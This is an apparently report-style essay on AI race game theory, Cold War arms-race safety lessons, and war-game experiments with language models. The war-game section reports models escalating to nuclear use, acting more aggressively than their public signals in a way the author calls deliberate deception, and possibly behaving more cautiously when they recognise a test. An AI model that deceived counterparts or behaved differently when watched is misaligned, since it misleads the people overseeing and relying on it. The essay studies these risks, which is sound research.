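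The last point depends on the assumption that careful development by one country does nothing to reduce the shared risk. If it did reduce the risk, a country might have a reason to hold back alone.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts for many rounds, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. If they value those returns enough and can threaten to accelerate permanently once the other side cheats, they can sustain restraint even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. This works best when p is high. As AGI comes to look imminent, the threat of losing future returns deters less, so an agreement would be easier to sustain if the countries made it early. The threat also works only if countries can detect cheating.

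Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding existential risks that build up over time to the model could create the conditions for cooperation. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan examines why the United States and China are speeding up AGI development while acknowledging that it could be catastrophic, even though standard investment theory favors waiting when a project is very uncertain. Tan models this as a pre-emption game, in which a state that waits risks letting its rival move first.

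### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two main assumptions behind the case for racing, if true, make a race too dangerous for states to want. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and care most about survival.

Their first danger is a Chinese attack on the American project before it is finished, which Aschenbrenner's plan also risks. Good security doesn't solve the problem, because China has more reason to attack if its spies can't steal the research. If they can, the United States has no lasting lead. China might be reassured only if it had a good chance of winning the race, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

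The next danger is loss of control. Slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast. Such rapid improvement would also leave engineers the least time to adapt their methods of control. The last danger is that the few people in charge of the system would seize power at home.

The paper concludes that the race is a trust dilemma. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, the printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended payoffs clear.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Holding back is better if q is more than 1/9, so the state needs to be only about 11 percent confident that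 its rival will hold back.

This figure is low only because mutual restraint is worth 10. If it were worth 3, the state would need to be more than 50 percent confident. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building below 10 percent.

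*The Manhattan Trap* is a good answer to anyone who thinks superintelligence would let one country disarm all the others. It is a weaker answer to a government that expects only a modest military edge, because such an edge would give China less reason to start a war.

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives a simple rule for telling a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma. Let W be the value of winning and X the harm from a catastrophe, both measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If its rival has stopped, a state gains by building alone only if the chance of catastrophe is below W/(W + X). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk above 10 percent makes the race a trust dilemma. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

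The rule doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a state can't lose to a rival that has stopped. But the fear of losing affects how much the states need to trust each other. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, W = 1, X = 9, and the states have equal chances if both build. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is as bad as the catastrophe, it needs to be at least 80 percent sure. An agreement is possible in both cases, but the second would require much better inspections.

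One commenter on the post objects that the people in charge may want superintelligence for themselves. A leader who hopes it will cure ageing might value winning far more than the country as a whole would.

### When a pause is in a state's interest

Roussel and colleagues, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, put several of these ideas into one model. Two states each choose whether to race or pause, and four variables determine what they do:

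- **The capability gap** is how far one state is ahead.
- **The winner's advantage**, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, C, uses the same scale. If C is 5, losing control costs five times what a safe win is worth.
- **Technological uncertainty**, σ, is described as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the equations it makes the result of the race more random, so it works like low decisiveness (m = 1/σ).

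In Roussel and colleagues' model, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. A pausing state takes no risk and can still win, so "pause" here means developing superintelligence slowly and safely, not forgoing it. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain.

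Four outcomes are possible. Both states race in "Preemption", and both pause in "Safe Harmony". In "Trust", mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, so the result depends on what each state expects the other to do. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races.

A simplified case shows where the boundaries come from. The following numbers are an illustration rather than the paper's own. The two states are equal, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0, and a racing state beats a pausing one 90 percent of the time. Each state's expected payoff is then:

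| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| **Race** | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If both states pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win. A state that races alone wins 90 percent of the time, and 85 percent of those wins are safe, so its chance of a safe win is 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5 percent. The chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.15 = 13.5 percent. A state that pauses alone has a 10 percent chance of a safe win and faces the same 13.5 percent risk from its rival. If both race, each has a 0.5 × 0.85 = 42.5 percent chance of a safe win, and the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent.

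If the rival pauses, racing is better when

0.765 − 0.135C > 0.5, so C < 0.265/0.135 ≈ 1.96.

If the rival races, pausing is better when

0.1 − 0.135C > 0.425 − 0.15C, so C > 0.325/0.015 ≈ 21.7.

Racing is therefore the only equilibrium if C is below about 2. From about 2 to 21.7, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. Above 21.7, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

The upper boundary is so high because pausing alone reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 13.5 percent, since the reckless rival usually wins. Pausing together would eliminate the risk. Pausing alone also reduces the state's own chance of a safe win from 42.5 to 10 percent, so a government would have to fear catastrophe very strongly to do it.

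In the middle range, the trust a state needs falls quickly as C rises. If C is 3, a state should pause only if it is at least 67 percent sure that its rival will. If C is 10, 14 percent is enough.

The paper's own formulas give lower boundaries for equal states, about 1.6 and 8.9 when W = 1 and σ = 0.1. A more random race, with σ = 0.2, lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9. Governments could therefore make restraint easier by credibly promising to share the benefits of superintelligence.

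Subversion requires a large gap between the leader and the laggard. Suppose that in the simplified case one state would win 95 percent of the time if both made the same choice. If this leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 5 to 32 percent. For any C between about 1.3 and 4.6, the laggard races and the leader still prefers to pause, because it would probably win anyway and doesn't want to cause a catastrophe itself. The laggard here is in the same position as the frustrated laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model.

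All these boundaries depend heavily on the assumed risk. If racing carried a 5 percent risk instead of 15 percent, with the rest of the simplified case unchanged, the boundaries for equal states would rise from 2 and 21.7 to about 7.9 and 75.

A state's decision to race also depends on how bad it thinks losing would be. Because losing without a catastrophe is worth 0 in this model, C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat. A government that regards Chinese or American domination as almost as bad as extinction has a C close to zero, and it will race even if it accepts the 15 percent risk. Two governments that agree on every technical fact about AI could therefore choose differently.

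Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly see loss of control as damaging, and they cite expert statements, opinion polls, and the summits and safety institutes set up since 2023. This evidence shows concern, but not how a president would weigh a catastrophe against losing the race.

### What the models leave out

Nearly all the models assume that safety measures slow development. Rendall and colleagues agree that it is faster and easier to build AGI without regard for safety. But accidents could slow a reckless country down, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that even minor ones might cause a public backlash that stalls its programme. If careful development were also faster, countries would not face a dilemma between safety and speed.

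A state also has to find out whether its rival is racing. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which satellites can detect. They admit that detection would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed much less computing power.

Inspections could themselves increase risk, because a state may have to reveal how advanced its AI is to show that it is keeping an agreement. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, hostile rivals take more risks when this information shows them that they are close. Ideally, inspectors would establish that nobody was racing without revealing who would win if the agreement broke down. Katzke and Futerman describe a related difficulty from the history of arms control, where inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often also expose military secrets.

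Mistaken beliefs could start a race that neither side needs. The simplified case assumes that both governments put the same value on C. Suppose instead that one dismisses loss of control as science fiction and sets C at 1, while the other sets it at 10. The first government races whatever its rival does. The second would much rather pause, but 10 is below 21.7, so it races too. Because one complacent government is enough to start a race, the models' results depend heavily on what leaders in Washington and Beijing actually believe.

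Most of the models have only two states, but an agreement among more states requires all of them to hold back. If each of four rivals is 90 percent likely to do so, independently of the others, the chance that they all will is only 66 percent. Companies within a state also compete with one another, so a government might have to stop a domestic race before it could promise other states anything.

The omission that matters most for normative control is domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues concede that they treat each nation as a single rational actor, whereas an American president, for example, has to think about an election every four years. A president might gain politically from appearing to win the race, then leave office before the worst consequences arrive.

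"Safety" in these equations means only the chance of avoiding a disaster, which is mostly a matter of technical control. If a state wins safely and its ruler then uses superintelligence to abolish elections, the outcome still counts as a safe win worth 1. The citizens might value a safe win much less, because it could easily leave them under a dictator. Suppose they value it at 0.5 in the simplified case, with the other payoffs unchanged. For them, the value of C below which racing alone is worthwhile then falls from about 2 to about 1. If C is 1.5 and the rival is willing to pause, the ruler should race but the citizens should want to stop. A legislature or a free press might force the ruler to take their view into account, but not if the programme is secret.

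## What earlier arms races did to safety and oversight

In the game models, rivals give up safety when they fear losing, but the modellers chose the payoffs. Governments faced this choice when they built nuclear and biological weapons, and historians can now read many of their files. Fear of a rival sometimes led officials to drop a safeguard, but they also added safeguards in the middle of the Cold War.

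### The Manhattan Project and the German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began out of fear of Germany. In June 1942 the American physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) notes that Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as American ones, an assumption that also supported his case for a faster programme. Germany decided that month not to rush to build a bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Hitler's advisers expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war.

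By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's nuclear programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while definite doubts remained. That November, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to have one soon. Groves seems not to have accepted this until the spring of 1945. It is almost impossible to prove that a secret programme doesn't exist, so his standard of proof allowed the American work to continue until Germany fell, after which it continued with Japan as the target.

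Only a small circle knew about this change of purpose, so nobody else could object to it. Makhijani interviewed several of the scientists and found they had no idea that officials had apparently rejected Germany as the first target as early as May 1943. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Joseph Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, although Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that his departure was more complicated than the usual account, that he left out of conscience. Other scientists stayed and tried to influence policy. The physicist Niels Bohr interested Roosevelt in bringing the Soviet Union in as a partner to avoid an arms race, but Churchill blocked the idea. In 1945 Leo Szilard, who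 had helped start the project, petitioned unsuccessfully for Japan to get an informed chance to surrender.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, still thinks racing Germany was reasonable. Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb, so it could have afforded a serious attempt to build one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists agrees that the scientists were right to start in 1942. The failure came later, when no institution was responsible for checking whether the original reason for the work still held.

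### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to fuse nuclei in the surrounding air or water. If that fusion released enough energy to heat the next layer, the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the idea to Arthur Compton. Compton thought accepting Nazi rule would be better than taking any chance of ending humanity.

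Manhattan Project scientists checked whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it couldn't. Hot air loses energy as radiation, and because the surrounding air is transparent, most of that energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report by three of the project's scientists, which found that these losses always exceed the energy gained from nuclear reactions in the air. Under the report's deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains at the worst temperature it considered, but no bomb then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature. The report, which came a year after the first nuclear test, ended by recommending more work.

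The project therefore kept its most important safeguard, the calculation itself, but lost independent review. Ord points out that wartime secrecy ruled out outside checks, and that the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe because their country wanted it so badly. He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem separately, or a "red team" could have argued for stopping.

He cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954 as evidence that such calculations can go wrong. The designers expected a yield of 5 megatons and assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the form they were counting on, and the yield was three times what they had predicted. They had spent longer on that calculation than on the ignition problem, and they understood the physics better.

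German scientists had a similar worry. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave him no final answer on whether a chain reaction could be kept under control. If either side had found a real danger, it could not have convinced the other without revealing its own programme.

### The missile gap

Belief in the missile gap took hold after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and many American experts feared blackmail or a surprise attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser at the time, who later revealed that a 1961 intelligence estimate had counted four Soviet missiles, against about forty American ones. The US Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but officials sidelined them. President Eisenhower also had reason to doubt it from spy-plane photographs, but he didn't publish them. When John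 F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, voters had no way to discover that the threat was imaginary.

The fear of surprise attack directly reduced safety. The US Air Force began keeping bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that missiles couldn't destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961 one of them broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. The flights ended only after crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium, years after Washington had learned that the missile gap was a myth.

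### Locks on American nuclear weapons

By 1960 the United States had put nuclear bombs on the aircraft of several European allies. Members of a congressional committee toured the bases that winter and found armed allied planes on the runways, in some cases with only one American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off. Weapons engineers had a remedy called a permissive action link, a switch that prevents anyone without the code from arming the bomb. Many officers disliked it because a lost code or a faulty switch could leave them with useless weapons in a war.

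Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe in 1962, but strategic bombers and land-based missiles didn't get comparable ones until the 1970s. Missile submarines had none throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, which the Air Force disputes.

The locks are good evidence that rivalry can delay a safeguard, because the officers' main objection was that they might slow the response to a Soviet attack. They are also good evidence for oversight, because the politicians who pressed for change had security clearances and a legal right to visit the bases, which the public did not.

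### The secret Soviet biological programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and possession of germ weapons. Within two years it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that secretly made them. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, said he had believed that the United States was cheating too. He visited old American weapons sites in December 1991, found no programme, and emigrated to the United States the following year.

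The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections, so other governments had no routine way to check whether the Soviet Union was complying. Soviet citizens couldn't object to a weapons program they didn't know existed. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible for years, and Russia admitted military responsibility only in 1992.

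The ban on biological weapons worked in the United States, and Harvard International Review counts it among the great successes of the Cold War, but it didn't stop the Soviet programme, the largest in the world. Secrecy did the most damage, because it hid the weapons from the countries they threatened and from the people who lived next to the factories.

### The 1983 false alarm and the dead hand

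In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared an American first strike, and new American missiles due in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes. The United States wasn't planning a surprise attack, but if a warning came, Moscow would have little time to find out whether it was real.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. According to later accounts, the military had put the system into service before it was ready. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that an attack would begin with only five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Only his superiors could have ordered a retaliatory strike, but they would have had just minutes to question a report of an attack.

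The Soviet Union was also building Perimeter, which Western writers call the "dead hand" and which entered service in 1985. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the military command, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country, transmitting firing orders to the remaining missiles. People involved in the project later said the leadership had considered and rejected a fully automatic version.

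Perimeter weakened political control by handing the decision to retaliate to junior officers. But it may also have made an accidental war less likely, because leaders who expected retaliation even after their deaths had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. The Soviet government kept the system secret, so it did not deter an American attack, and nobody outside could question its design.

### Safeguards that rivals added

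Castle Bravo's fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and people in the Marshall Islands, and protests against testing spread. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This was easier than most arms control because scientists in other countries could measure the fallout, so governments couldn't hide the harm, and could detect such tests from far away, so the treaty didn't need inspectors. The treaty also allowed the rivals to keep developing weapons through underground tests.

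President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The country gave up little, because it already had nuclear weapons to deter attack. Germ weapons were also unreliable in battle, and cheap enough that their spread would mostly help weaker states. A government that expected superintelligence to bring dominance would find this kind of unilateral restraint much harder.

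Control of nuclear weapons also tightened, though not steadily. After the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his permission, and in 1946 Congress put the weapons programme under a civilian commission. In the 1950s Eisenhower transferred most of the weapons to the military and secretly gave some commanders advance authority to use them in an emergency. The locks then restored part of the president's control. In 1962 a Pentagon official described them in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones.

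Most of these changes suited the leaders who made them. A president has good reason to want nuclear weapons that a rogue officer can't fire, but much less reason to let Congress or the public review plans for using them. Eisenhower's advance authorisations stayed secret for decades. Technical control therefore improved during the rivalry, but public accountability improved much less.

### Was rivalry to blame?

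Armed forces also cut corners when no rival is close behind. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme manager admitted that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

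If a budget deadline can cause this kind of failure, some Cold War failures might have happened without the Soviet Union. Scharre also notes that armed forces have strong reasons of their own to want weapons that work and obey orders. The Goldsboro crash and the delayed locks are the clearest evidence that rivalry weakened safety, because the Air Force kept the bombers flying, and officers resisted the locks, to be ready for a Soviet attack. In the Manhattan Project, the effects of the war and its secrecy are hard to separate from those of the race itself.

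### How far the analogy holds

Scharre argues that military competition in AI isn't an arms race. He uses a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, which requires military spending on both sides to grow abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year instead of the usual 4 or 5. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma". His historical example is poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French research, and which hurt both sides without giving either much advantage.

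The figure is old, and military budgets are a poor measure if the decisive systems come from commercial laboratories. Scharre replies that counting private investment would make "arms race" even less accurate, since most of that money doesn't go into weapons. He is right about the term, but a state could still rush to use a commercial system in its armed forces. Four differences matter more for safety:

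- Private firms do most of the work. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, from a Washington think tank, stresses that they are pursuing profit. They can cut corners to beat each other whatever governments do. On the other hand, employees, customers and courts can object to a company's conduct more easily than anyone could object to the Manhattan Project.
- AI is harder to count than missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a state could fake an advance and provoke its rivals into chasing something impossible.
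- AI is useful in civilian life. Giving up nuclear weapons doesn't deprive hospitals or schools of anything, whereas a broad ban on AI would. Biology is the closer parallel, and Biopreparat hid inside a civilian industry.
- AI may act on its own. A bomb can't pick its own lock or persuade a guard to open it. A superintelligence might, so the success of locks on nuclear weapons says little about whether similar controls would hold.

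Katzke and Futerman dispute the middle two points for superintelligence. They argue that a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI and separate from the wider economy, and that inspections have worked under these conditions in the past. This is plausible for a secret government project with its own data centres, but much less so if a company builds superintelligence by improving the models it sells to the public.

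The nuclear industry also eventually had agreed standards for acceptable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that Cold War risk analysis established thresholds that regulators still use for safety-critical and defence systems, while AI has none. It also argues that AI companies and some safety organisations have set their own thresholds, using a supposed arms race to justify the risks they prefer. Nuclear scientists also began by setting the threshold themselves, as the ignition question shows.

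### The danger of arms-race language

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) warned that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. In 2021, Scharre likewise urged governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" because such claims give other states a reason to take shortcuts. He wanted the United States to publicise its testing instead, and to spend money on it as a signal that others would believe.

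Later critics have looked at who benefits from the language of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted it, and draws on work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that dropping safety rules doesn't make a country safer, partly because leads disappear so fast. By the measure he cites, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

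Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that a leader's progress can speed up its rivals. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it kept the method secret, but competitors learned that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. The Soviet Union likewise built an atomic bomb sooner by stealing American secrets. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last, as in stealth aircraft, which depend on manufacturing skill that is hard to copy. They also accept that AI able to improve itself might produce a durable lead, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to prevent this.

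These critics argue persuasively that a false belief in a race can do harm, but their favourite historical examples involve rivals that turned out to be weak. Biopreparat was real, and Western governments underestimated it until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. An official who had learned only from the missile gap might have dismissed early reports of it as another false alarm.

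## Experiments and war games on escalation and human supervision

As armed forces adopt AI, many more officers will have to decide, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, whether to trust a machine. The machine may recommend a response as well as raise the alarm. Experiments can test what AI recommends in a crisis and whether people catch its mistakes. Researchers can repeat these experiments, unlike the crises of the Cold War, but participants know that nobody will die, so they may not act as they would in a real crisis.

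### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 warheads. State Beta had a much larger army, 347 warheads and an unpredictable leader. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

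On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move, and finally chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 possible actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Actions at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

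Both sides made nuclear threats in 95 percent of the games. In 95 percent, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, and in 76 percent at least one side threatened all-out nuclear attack. The models differed in how far they went:

| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
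|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but accidents twice turned a lesser action into it. The figures for tactical use may be a little too high because they count every action from limited nuclear use upwards. Two of the higher steps are threats, so a game could count as tactical use without anyone firing a weapon.

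No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear-level action.

### Deception and deadlines

Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation. In the middle range, where the nuclear options begin, its actions went further than its signals 70 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 identified this pattern but attributed it to poor self-control. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, and it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait".

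Payne considers much of this deliberate deception. The models' private notes support that interpretation, and Payne had them write their assessments before choosing an action, so they could not invent reasons afterwards. But a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice.

Deadlines had the largest effect. Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn maximum, and twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, then won six of eight with a deadline. It reached tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then, on turn 19 of 20, ordered several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. In the same scenario, GPT-5.2 had written on turn 13 that time pressure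 might bias it towards worst-case interpretations, but it still escalated.

Payne admits that the effect of the deadlines is hard to separate from the scenarios that contained them. In one, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that they had to consider all options when the alternative was national annihilation. Instructions like these would encourage nuclear use even without a deadline. The scenario about mining rights is better evidence, because it contained no mention of a threat to national survival and GPT-5.2 still reached tactical nuclear use. Claude, however, escalated to about the same level with or without deadlines.

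### What the games rewarded

The rules of Payne's game help explain why the models escalated so much. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats of all-out attack counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. Victory depended on territory, not on how many people survived, so making concessions mostly moved a model closer to defeat. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a still more one-sided prompt, in which the model's leaders expect it to win, the enemy cannot retaliate, and civilians are not mentioned.

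*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a very different result, from a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking them from a menu. They avoided war in the first version of the game and again in a second, in which Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, in which Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

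League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not know which difference from Payne's design mattered. They argue that the objective causes the escalation, and contrast this with the explanation of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. Both explanations could be right, since an order to win might bring out habits that a model learned from that text.

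In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one model played eight countries in each simulation, choosing from 27 kinds of action over 14 days. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback escalated most severely.

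In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this study with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they added an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting, the average escalation score fell by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear actions fell from about six in ten simulations to none. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48 percent.

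Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. One small model tested in one scenario is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially as the score ignores whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that always recommended surrender would score very well. The finding is also less reassuring for normative control than it looks, because a government can delete a 50-word instruction as easily as it can add one, and the public would have no way of knowing.

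### Would a model give the same advice in a real crisis?

Payne's 95 percent is not an estimate of how often AI would recommend nuclear strikes to a real government. A model that reads about State Alpha and its share of territory has good reason to treat the exercise as a game, and people launch nuclear weapons in computer games without wanting to kill anyone. Payne compares the models with the historical record, in which no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945, rather than with human players of the same game, who might also have used nuclear weapons often.

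Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. This is better evidence that models and people differ, but the models tested are now very old.

A test could also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that recognises the test might behave more cautiously during it than when a general is using it.

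The models' sensitivity to framing probably carries over to real use better than how often they chose nuclear weapons, because real officers also give their advisers objectives, deadlines and descriptions of the enemy. Newer models still respond to such details. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland, and all eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion. "Escalation" included harsh rhetoric and economic pressure, so the result is weak evidence about nuclear war. But it suggests that a model could pass a safety test with one description of a crisis and give much more aggressive advice when an officer describes the same crisis differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), from the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think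 tank, tests this directly by adding sentences that, for instance, describe a threat as one to national survival.

Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that war games with language models should not inform real planning without a safety case that others can audit. For now, Matlin thinks they should be used to stress-test models that might influence decisions. Matlin also worries that a language model may act as both player and referee, so that its wording determines both what a country attempts and what happens next. In Rivera and colleagues' game, for example, a language model wrote the daily summary of world events that the countries responded to, so some of the escalation could have come from the model acting as referee.

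### Do people correct a mistaken machine?

A person would normally decide whether to act on a model's advice to use a weapon. Scale AI's *Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Human control protects against bad advice only if the person recognises it as bad. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

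*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right.

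Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After advice from the AI, people with very little background in AI switched about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Reliance on AI seems to increase with a little knowledge and decrease with a lot. People who did badly in the practice rounds also switched more often, which is sensible if the AI is better at the task than they are.

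This measure counts every change of answer, including corrections prompted by good advice. It therefore shows how much people rely on AI, but not how often they rely on it too much.

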